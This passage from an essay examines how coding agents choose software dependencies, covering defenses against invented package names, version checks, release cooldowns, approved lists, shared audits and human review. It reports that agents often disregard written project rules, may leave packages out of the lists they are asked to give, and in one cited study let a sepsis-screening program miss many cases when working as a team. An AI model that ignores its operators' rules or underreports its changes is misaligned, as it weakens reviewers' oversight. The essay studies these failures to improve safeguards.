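The 88% reduction mentioned earlier comes from a method that Spracklen and Koushanfar call adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming requests, and a program checks the package names in its answers against PyPI. Training then makes the registered names more likely and the unregistered ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and training continues, so the model does not just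 memorize one wording.

In a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the share of package names that were invented fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on four coding tests rose slightly. In a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

However, the researchers trained each model on 20 requests and tested it only on 40 rewordings of them, two for each request. The results show that the improvement persists when requests are reworded, but they provide little evidence about new tasks.

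In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their method, BOUND, on new requests. BOUND finds the five parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones, and trains a small adjustment to those parts. This takes less than two minutes. The average share of invented names across three models fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The starting rate was high because the researchers chose requests that reliably led models to invent names.

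When the edited models wrote programs instead of listing packages, the share of invented packages fell by only 12.8%. This figure is more relevant because writing programs is closer to what a coding agent does. Two of the three models also scored about 1.4 percentage points lower on a coding test.

Some rival editing methods seemed to do better only if real packages were not counted. One mostly stopped Llama 3.1 from recommending packages at all. It cut the share of answers that contained an invented name from 83% to 16%, but afterward only 1.1% of answers named any real package.

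### Eight models compared

In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses that do not change the model, using eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval, which searches the registry for packages relevant to the request and adds five of them to the prompt, did best on average. It reduced the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%.

For JavaScript, however, retrieval raised the share of invented packages in seven of the eight models. With Google's smallest model, retrieval cut that share from 39.9% to 2.9% in Rust but raised it from 33.7% to 60.9% in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suggest that their npm search index or its settings may be the cause. Retrieval also made answers 10% to 70% slower in PackMonitor's tests.

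No defense worked best in every case. Asking the model to check and revise its own list worked best for Llama 3.1 but was less reliable for other models. Always choosing the highest-scoring token requires no extra steps, and it lowered the average to 25.6%. It also scored highest for usefulness, measured by whether the recommended packages resembled the one the task was based on. One of the more elaborate methods raised the average to 38.0%.

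The researchers also asked the models to use packages that do not exist. The share of package names they invented rose sharply for nearly every model and language. Retrieval or self-revision gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language, but even then more than a third of the names were usually invented.

| Defense | Tested on | Invented names before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
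| PackMonitor | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 8.4% | 0% |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% |
| BOUND | Three open models, new requests | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval | Eight open models, four languages | 29.7% | 18.1% |

The tasks differed too much to rank the methods by their "after" figures. All these models are also far smaller than the ones behind leading coding agents, which invent names less often to begin with.

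For a coding agent, I think a plain registry lookup is the better choice because it works with any model and needs no training. Spracklen and Koushanfar object that a filter leaves the model's error rate unchanged, delays every answer, and may get another invented name when the model tries again. These objections are fair for a chat assistant, but an agent that installs packages has to contact the registry anyway.

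### When someone registers an invented name

Most of these defenses rely on a list of registered names, so, like a plain lookup, they don't stop a harmful package once somebody has registered it under an invented name. PackMonitor's developers recommend refreshing the list regularly to keep it accurate, but a refreshed list would include the harmful package. An old list would exclude it, but would also exclude every good package published since the list was made.

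Spracklen and Koushanfar warn that their retraining method will train the model to recommend a harmful package if the registry it checks names against already contains that package. They say the training should use a copy of the registry that someone has audited for such packages.

BOUND is stricter and counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. This excludes names that people registered later, but it also excludes all new packages and does nothing about older harmful ones. A list of team-approved packages would avoid these problems, but someone has to approve each package.

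### Versions and known vulnerabilities

Registries also list every release of a package, so a program can look up a version as easily as a name, provided its source is up to date. In YUL's tests, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice consulted a search service for Java packages whose index was out of date. The model's memory was also out of date. When YUL told it about a release newer than its training data, it concluded in one run that the release did not exist.

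An audit tool finds known vulnerabilities by comparing each package and version with a database of advisories, which are public notices of security problems. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends running such a tool on every AI-generated list of dependencies before merging. It also recommends making a project's automatic checks fail if the tool finds anything.

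This rule would have caught all the vulnerable versions in Singla and colleagues' study, provided the tool used the same database. The agent could usually have switched to a safer version. Otherwise, it would have needed a different package, or someone would have had to accept the risk. A strict rule also blocks some harmless choices, because the project may not use the vulnerable code in a package that the tool flags.

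An audit can find only problems that somebody has reported. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages, some of which the advisories had missed. A clean result is also weaker evidence that a package is safe when the package is obscure, since fewer people have looked for problems in it.

### Whether the version is current

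YUL also rejects a change if the agent requests an outdated release or a range of versions that excludes the newest one. It reports which version to use, and the agent tries again.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning any package. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did every task three times without YUL and three times with it. These are the runs without YUL in which the agent chose an outdated version, leaving out those in which it did not use the expected package:

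| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Most of the outdated versions were for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated workflows. Without them, the rates of outdated versions are 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions have no installation command, so both agents typed a version from memory. For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest release, and neither chose an outdated version.

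In the runs with YUL, Opus again started with an outdated version 42 times and ended on the latest release in 39 of those cases. DeepSeek started with an outdated version 54 times and ended on the latest release in 52. GitHub Actions accounted for 56 of these 91 corrections. In the other ecosystems, YUL corrected 35 of 38 outdated versions.

The five failures had three causes. Two of Opus's outdated versions were in a part of the Rust manifest that YUL could not read. In another run, Opus kept an older version because the project needed it for compatibility. In the other two failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible attempt to manipulate it. Opus gave no sign of this, probably because Claude Code instructs its model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode showed DeepSeek only an error of unknown origin.

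An outdated version is not always a mistake. One task involved an old version of Java, and both agents usually chose an older release of the Kotlin programming language that still worked with it. The experiment also counted outdated versions rather than vulnerable ones, so it does not show how much safer YUL made the projects.

### Waiting before adopting a release

People have had the least time to examine a package's newest release. Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a harmful release under its name. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarizes William Woodruff's case for waiting a few days before adopting any release. People usually discover harmful releases within hours, so a project that waits would avoid most of them.

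Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* describes two attacks. In one, harmful versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package for web requests, were discovered about three hours after their release. In the other, the harmful packages were available for about four hours. Waiting seven days before installing new releases would have been more than enough to avoid both.

Waiting before adopting a new release began as a way to avoid broken software. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) report in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that the update tool Renovate introduced the wait in 2019 because publishers can withdraw an npm release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main reason in 2025 and 2026, when many package managers added the feature. Dependabot made a three-day wait its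 default in August 2026, according to Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026). Gooding (2026) reports in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Rust's package manager will offer an optional wait from Rust 1.100.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) gives some idea of how often a waiting period holds up ordinary releases. Jurković's company set up a server that withholds new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days, the server refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases. Waiting can also delay security fixes, although Nesbitt notes that Dependabot and Renovate can now exempt them.

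Critics quoted by Socket, a security company, object that a patient attacker can outlast the wait, and some attacks would. The xz-utils backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, and a harmful package that has sat in the registry for months under an invented name would also pass. Security scanners and maintainers can examine a release without waiting for ordinary users to install it, which addresses another worry, that nobody will discover harmful releases if everyone waits.

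A wait can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt mentions that an investigation of an attack on Nx, a set of development tools, found that an old version of the package manager pnpm had ignored the setting that imposes the wait. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they do not recognize a setting.

YUL and a waiting period can conflict. Suppose a package released version 3.2 two days ago and version 3.1 forty days ago, and the agent learned the much older version 2.4 in training. YUL would reject 2.4 and 3.1 and require 3.2. A seven-day waiting period would block 3.2 but allow the other two. If a project used both rules and required an exact version, the agent could not satisfy both.

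YUL's rule lowers the risk from vulnerabilities that a newer release has fixed, but raises the risk of installing a harmful or broken release before anyone has noticed the problem. A waiting period does the reverse, and Sharma and colleagues criticize waiting periods for keeping projects on outdated versions longer.

A sensible compromise would be to require the newest release that is at least a week old, except for security fixes. In the example, the agent would use 3.1. This would probably keep most of YUL's benefit, because the versions agents have memorized are often much more than a week out of date. In the experiment, both agents specified version 4 of a common GitHub action when version 7 was available. Sharma and colleagues did not test such a rule.

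### Who published it

Registries also record who published each release. A program can check whether the release came from the usual account, how old the package is, and what else the publisher has released. OWASP advises being suspicious of packages that have very few downloads, are less than 30 days old, or have a single maintainer with no other packages. Checking for these signs should catch many harmful packages newly registered under invented names, but it would also flag many programmers' legitimate first packages.

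Checking the publisher's identity fails when an attacker gets control of a trusted account. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* lists a 2026 case in which Nx Console, an editor extension from a verified publisher, contained a backdoor for 18 minutes. A waiting period of even one day would have avoided that release.

Some protections work even if nobody spots the bad package. According to Nesbitt, npm versions 12 and later block installation scripts, like the one in the malicious eslint-scope release, unless the project allows them.

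### Checking the date package

Suppose the agent proposes the obscure date package from the earlier example. The package and the version both exist, and no advisory mentions the package. Its last release was four years ago, so it clears any waiting period, and the same person has published every release.

It also counts as current, because the last release of an abandoned package is always its latest, so YUL would accept it. If the agent had instead asked for a version of dateutil one release behind, YUL would have blocked it, although dateutil is the better choice.

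A check on download counts might flag the date package, but it would also flag a good package that few people use. None of the checks would reveal that the project already has dateutil, or that the new package sometimes swaps the day and the month.

### What is left for the reviewer

Programs should do all the lookups. Even someone who has used a package for ten years is unlikely to remember which of its releases have known vulnerabilities, and a program can check dozens of transitive dependencies as easily as one package. The third premise, that a reviewer cannot judge an unfamiliar package in the time available, is therefore much weaker for lookups than for the rest of the decision.

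People still have to decide whether the risk of making an exception is acceptable. An older version may be the only one that works with the project, and a vulnerability may be in code that the project never runs. An agent can gather evidence about such cases.

The reviewer also has to judge whether the project needs the package and whether the package suits the project's data. A program could help by listing installed packages with similar descriptions, and that list might well include dateutil. Someone would still need to know which dates the project has to read and whether the team wants to rely on a package with one maintainer.

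Reviewers could also become less careful when a package passes its checks. In the used-car experiment, people were more willing to follow advice when its sources agreed. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that the date package has passed five checks might be more likely to approve it, even though none of them tested whether it reads dates correctly.

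## Rules that keep choices within what someone can judge

A program can confirm that the obscure date package exists and has no known vulnerabilities, but it cannot decide whether the project should use the package. If a team doesn't want to leave that decision to a reviewer who has never heard of the package, it can restrict what the agent may choose, rely on people elsewhere who have examined the package, or change how it reviews new packages.

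### Restricting the agent's choice

The simplest restriction is a list of approved packages. Someone examines each package once, when no pull request is waiting on it, and agents can then add it to any of the organization's projects. OWASP recommends keeping such a list. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a summit on government software security asked for a "paved path", a secure option that is also the easy one. An approved list provides this if agents can install anything on it without asking but must ask before installing anything else.

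A reuse rule goes further by requiring the agent to use the standard library or a package the project already has, and to add a new one only if neither will do. Developers can put such rules in a context file, which the agent reads before each task, or in a skill, which it loads when a task seems to call for it. A skill for choosing packages might require the agent to look for a standard library function first, check when a package was last released and how many projects depend on it, and refuse to suggest a package it cannot verify.

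Agents often don't follow written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from context files against the changes that agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of repository policies, the best model complied 63.8% of the time, or 71.2% when the researchers gathered the policies for it. Many violations happened while the agent was working, so a reviewer who saw only the final code would have missed them.

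Coding agents may be especially likely to break rules against adding packages. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents readily followed rules that added a step, such as running a check, but not rules that required restraint, even when the researchers showed them the exact clause. A ban on new packages also requires restraint, but it leaves the agent another way to finish the task, so agents may follow it more often than a rule that requires them to stop.

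Nobody seems to have tested approved lists on coding agents yet. Lulla and Zhang plan to compare a list of approved packages with a list of banned ones, and to compare a firm prohibition with a mild preference.

An approved list relies less on the agent following instructions, because a program can compare the manifest with the list and reject any package that isn't on it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a tool that turns many kinds of written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Reuse rules are harder to enforce. A program can check that the agent added no package, but it can't easily detect that the agent wrote a second date parser instead of calling dateutil.

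The rules may also be wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found that existing code already broke 14 of 58 rules about external libraries when the rules were written. An agent that trusts these rules will misjudge what the project uses. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

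A short list of what the project already has may help more than a general rule. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* tested this with functions the agent had written earlier. The agent reused 30.0% of the functions it should have when it had no information about them, 67.8% when it had a list of their names and what they did, and 29.2% when it had their complete source code. Part of the difference may be because only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. With the list, the agent also reused less of the project's other code, which was not listed (50.5%, compared with 58.9% without it).

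The experiment used one model and did not involve packages. Still, a file with a one-line description of each installed package would be easy to try. A note there that dateutil reads ISO 8601 dates might have kept the agent from proposing another parser.

Whoever writes an approved list has to judge every package on it, and those judgments can go out of date as the packages change. A team could also fill the list with packages that were popular five years ago and make it tedious to add newer ones. An approved list therefore needs someone to maintain it and a reasonably quick way to request additions.

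### How to measure restraint

Singla and colleagues call their proposed benchmark DepDec-Bench. Its tasks fall into four families:

| Task family | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse-available | The project already has a suitable package | Use that package |
| Justified-add | The project lacks something the task needs | Add an approved package |
| Avoid-unnecessary | A new package would work but is not needed | Use the standard library or the project's own code |
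| Policy-safe selection | The task requires a change of version | Choose an allowed version with no known vulnerability |

Each task has two versions, one with the package rules in the prompt and one without them. The benchmark scores the agent by those rules in both. An agent that does well only when it sees the rules can follow a policy but doesn't choose well by itself.

The benchmark runs the project's tests and scores the choice of packages separately. The agent gets credit for reusing an existing package only if a record of the program running, such as a log of loaded modules, shows that the program used it. The agent loses points for adding an unneeded package, using a banned one or choosing a version with a known vulnerability. If it chooses a vulnerable version, the benchmark also records how large an upgrade would fix it.

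An agent that never added a package would do well in two of the task families but fail the tasks where adding one is justified. Singla and colleagues therefore plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has the package. An agent's discrimination could be measured with the same subtraction used earlier for reviewers. If it adds a package in 90% of the tasks that need one and 20% of those that don't, its discrimination is 70 percentage points.

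DepDec-Bench is only a design so far, and no agent has a score on it. Its scores will also depend on its designers' opinions. For example, the description of the date task doesn't specify whether an agent passes if it uses `datetime.fromisoformat`, which might be the best repair for a project that supports only recent versions of Python.

### The cost of custom code

An agent that is not allowed to add a package can write the code itself, as newer Claude models increasingly do. The reviewer can then read every line in the diff, which is an advantage over a package whose code stays in the registry.

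But the code an agent writes in place of a package is also unfamiliar to the reviewer, and no other project has tested it. Thousands of projects have run dateutil on strange dates for years, and some of their users have reported problems. A new forty-line parser has been run only on the project's own tests, some of which the agent may also have written. No vulnerability database covers the parser, so an audit tool will never flag it, and nobody outside the project will fix it.

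Reviewers may not object to this code even when it duplicates existing code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests from one popular Python project in AIDev. It used a model to rate how similar each new function was to the project's existing functions. The highest rating in each pull request averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, so agents seem to have duplicated existing code more often. In a larger set of Python projects, review comments on agents' pull requests expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's.

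Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers overlook the duplication. They may be right, but they did not check whether reviewers had mentioned it, and a reviewer can reject duplicate code politely. The ratings also come from a single project.

For some tasks, custom code is clearly worse than an unfamiliar package. In one DepDec-Bench task, the agent must verify a cryptographic signature, and any homemade method counts as unsafe. Such a method can pass every ordinary test and still accept a forged signature. I would allow custom code only if the reviewer can read and test it during the review and a mistake would do little harm. A parser for one fixed timestamp format probably qualifies, but one for all of ISO 8601 probably doesn't, because the standard also covers week numbers, days of the year and several ways of writing time zones.

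### Borrowing someone else's judgment

If nobody on a team knows a package, the team may be able to rely on another team's audit of it. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* describes a tool that does this for Rust. An audit records that a particular person examined a particular version of a package and found that it met a stated standard. When a change adds or updates a package, including a transitive dependency, the tool looks for an audit by the project's own developers or by an organization they trust. If it finds none, it rejects the change.

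Sharing audits is worthwhile because Rust projects use many of the same packages. When Mozilla counted, the Firefox browser had 406 dependencies, the Rust compiler 357, and Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, 310. The three had 107 packages in common. An auditor can also examine only the changes since a version that someone else has audited. In the manual's example, importing Mozilla's audits reduces one review from 2,033 lines to 17.

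Other large projects also take part. In *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023), Google announced that it would publish its audits for anyone to import. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, describes audits as fairly lightweight but offers developers help if a change requires them to audit 10,000 lines or more.

A project that accepts one organization's audits, such as Google's, does not automatically accept audits from everyone that organization trusts. A project can also decide to trust everything a particular publisher releases, but it must set an end date for that trust.

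An audit covers less than a reviewer might assume. Under the stricter of the tool's two built-in standards, "safe-to-deploy", an auditor certifies that the package will not introduce a serious security vulnerability. Auditors have to understand the riskiest parts of the code but don't have to check all its logic. A date package that sometimes swapped the day and the month could pass, and the audit would not show that the project already had another date parser.

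People who import an audit also can't tell how careful the auditor was. Mozilla concedes in its manual that "there is no real way to check their work", and recommends accepting audits only from people the organization would trust to approve a stranger's code on their own. The tool lets developers exempt a package from the audit requirement. This makes it easy to adopt, since every package already in use starts out exempt, but a developer in a hurry can exempt a new one too. An agent could do the same if it were allowed to edit the list of exemptions, so a person should have to approve every change to that list.

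The tool has been in use for years, but nobody seems to have measured how many bad packages it has kept out.

Popularity is a poor substitute for an audit. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) tested a program that estimates the risk of Rust packages partly from their popularity. The program labeled as "safe" or "low severity" most of the packages it checked from a public database of security advisories. About 75% of the packages in that database were among the 10% most downloaded. Some of the advisories warned only that a package was no longer maintained, but a reviewer would want to know that too.

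### How much vetting would npm need?

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated the effects of vetting the most influential npm maintainers and packages. Vetting a maintainer meant confirming their identity, training them in security and making sure their account was well protected. Vetting a package meant examining the code of each new release before users could install it.

| Vetted | Effect on the average package |
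|---|---|
| 140 maintainers | Half as many unvetted maintainers to trust |
| 600 maintainers | Fewer than 5 unvetted maintainers to trust |
| 300 packages | Half as many unvetted packages to trust |
| 1,500 packages | A tenth as many |
| 4,000 packages | A twenty-fifth as many |

These numbers are small for a registry that had more than 150,000 maintainers. But they come from a simulation that assumed a vetted maintainer or package posed no further risk. A well-trained maintainer can still lose control of an account, and an examiner can miss a backdoor. Halving the number of unvetted packages also doesn't halve the chance of harm, unless every package is equally dangerous.

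The work would also continue with every new release. Examining one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages meant reading more than 100,000 changed lines. If each package had ten releases a year, the total would be over a million lines.

The data end in April 2018, when npm had about 677,000 packages. By 2023 it had well over a million, so the numbers needed today could be quite different. The main finding, that a few packages and people account for much of the exposure, probably still holds.

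Vetting the most popular packages would do little for the obscure date package, which would be among the last anyone examined. It would help more with its dependencies, since those are more likely to be popular.

### Changing the review

A team can also keep its agents' choices open and review new packages differently from other changes. None of the usual proposals has been through a trial with people reviewing packages:

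| Change to the review | Status |
|---|---|
| A separate decision for each new package | In use, but its effect is unmeasured |
| A named person who knows the package | In use for some Rust code; similar idea tested on AI agents |
| A written reason that covers the alternatives | Proposed; related explanations tested in other tasks |
| Rotating reviewers | Proposed |
| Auditing long runs of approvals | Proposed |

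Requiring a separate decision on each new package keeps reviewers from overlooking its line in the manifest among two hundred lines of ordinary code. GitHub can require approval from particular people when certain files change, and OWASP recommends this for sensitive files. Manifests also change for routine updates, so the rule should apply only when a package name is new to the project.

The time spent on review depends on how often agents add packages. Suppose a team reviews ten agent pull requests a day and spends an hour on each one that adds a package. The team would spend an hour every eight working days at Twist and Zhang's overall rate, or every three at their rate for Python and C#. Most teams could spare that time. If Singla and colleagues' much higher count is more accurate, the same team would see about seven additions a day and would need an approved list to deal with most of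 them.

If anyone on the team knows a package, that person should decide whether to use it. Google's Fuchsia operating system project assigns some of its audits this way. Any trusted developer can certify that a Rust package is safe to run or deploy, but only members of a specialist group can certify code that uses Rust's "unsafe" features, which bypass some of the compiler's checks. For ordinary packages, a program could search the team's past code to find who has used the package. If it finds nobody, someone has to volunteer to learn it.

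Relying on named people causes delays when they are busy or on vacation. The automatic checks are still necessary, because even someone who knows a package well can miss a malicious release.

The agent should give a written reason for each new package. Fok and Weld found in other tasks that explanations help mainly when people can verify them, so the reason should include something the reviewer can test, such as a date that dateutil can't read. The reviewer should take the list of new packages from the manifest and lockfile, not from the agent's message. Lulla and Zhang predict that agents leave some packages out even when told to name them all, and they plan to test this in an experiment.

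Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests. This might prevent habituation, but it could also make reviewers less familiar with the code. At Microsoft, the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful roughly doubled between the first and third time they saw a part of the code. A team could rotate general reviews and still send every new date-handling package to the person who knows about dates.

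They also suggest having someone else check the work of a reviewer who has approved many changes in a row. A long run of approvals doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 95% of an agent's changes are sound, a reviewer who judges every one correctly has a 36% chance of approving the next 20. Checking a random sample of approvals would be fairer, and would also catch a careless reviewer whose occasional rejections break up the run.

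Their last suggestion is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rates have changed, alongside any defects that appeared later. Reviewers would learn little about packages from it, because an unnecessary second date-parsing package may never cause a recorded defect.

### AI reviewers

An AI could examine each new package in much more depth than a busy reviewer. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents carried out 22 audits of 19 Rust packages, which led to 269 confirmed findings. Of these, 213 were cases of undefined behavior, where the language doesn't specify what the program will do. Tools that detect memory errors in running programs confirmed many of them, so people didn't have to rely on the AI's judgment alone. The number of problems the agents missed is unknown.

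No such tool can confirm that a package suits the project. If the reviewing model makes the same error as the first, such as treating dateutil as unable to read a timestamp, the review won't catch it. Because the five models Churilov tested shared fewer than 5% of their invented package names, using a different model for the review should reduce this risk, but it won't eliminate the risk.

There is also evidence that agents working together can be less careful than one working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model, build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. The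 researchers compared how many cases the team's program caught with how many were caught by a program that a single agent built alone.

The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 36 with Opus 4.7 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part of the program did not reliably close the gap. It made little difference whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager, or whether they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

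Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, worked better, though not equally well for every model. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. But the model that labeled these behaviors was also given each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels. The same behaviors explained the gap much less clearly in another task, recommending news articles.

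The experiment suggests that adding an AI reviewer to a team of agents may achieve little if no agent is responsible for the result, although it did not involve choosing packages and every reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. A team could make one agent responsible for all new packages and let it remove the needless ones, but this is untested. OWASP advises that every AI-written change should also have a human owner, and that an AI's approval should not replace a person's. The owner could then decide what to do if, for example, the date package loses its maintainer.

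### A procedure for the date package

These measures can be combined into a short procedure, though nobody has tested the combination. When an agent proposes a new package, the team asks these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Does the project already have something that does the job?
2. Does the standard library do it, in every version of the language that the project supports?
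3. Could the agent write code for it that a reviewer can read and test during the review, and would a mistake be cheap?
4. Is there a suitable package that is on the approved list or that someone on the team knows well?
5. Will someone examine the new package and take responsibility for it?

If every answer is "no", the team rejects the package. Any package accepted on the basis of the last two questions also has to pass the automatic checks.

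The reviewer rejects the obscure date package at the first question. She finds dateutil in the manifest, runs the failing timestamp through `isoparse`, sees that it works, and asks the agent to use dateutil instead. This takes a few minutes, and she doesn't need to know anything about the new package.

Now suppose the project also has to read dates that customers type, such as "in three weeks" or "03/04/2026". Neither dateutil nor the standard library can parse "in three weeks". A homemade parser would need a rule for every phrase customers used, so it would soon be too long to check in a review. Nobody on the team knows a package that does this, and the approved list has none, so one developer agrees to spend an hour reviewing the agent's suggestion.

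She reads the agent's reasons, checks the lockfile to see what else the package would bring in, and tries it on a few hundred dates that customers have typed, including "03/04/2026", which means April 3 in Britain and March 4 in the United States. If the package sometimes swaps the day and the month, she will probably find out from this test. She can then try another package, or suggest that customers pick the date from a calendar so the project doesn't need a parser for typed dates.
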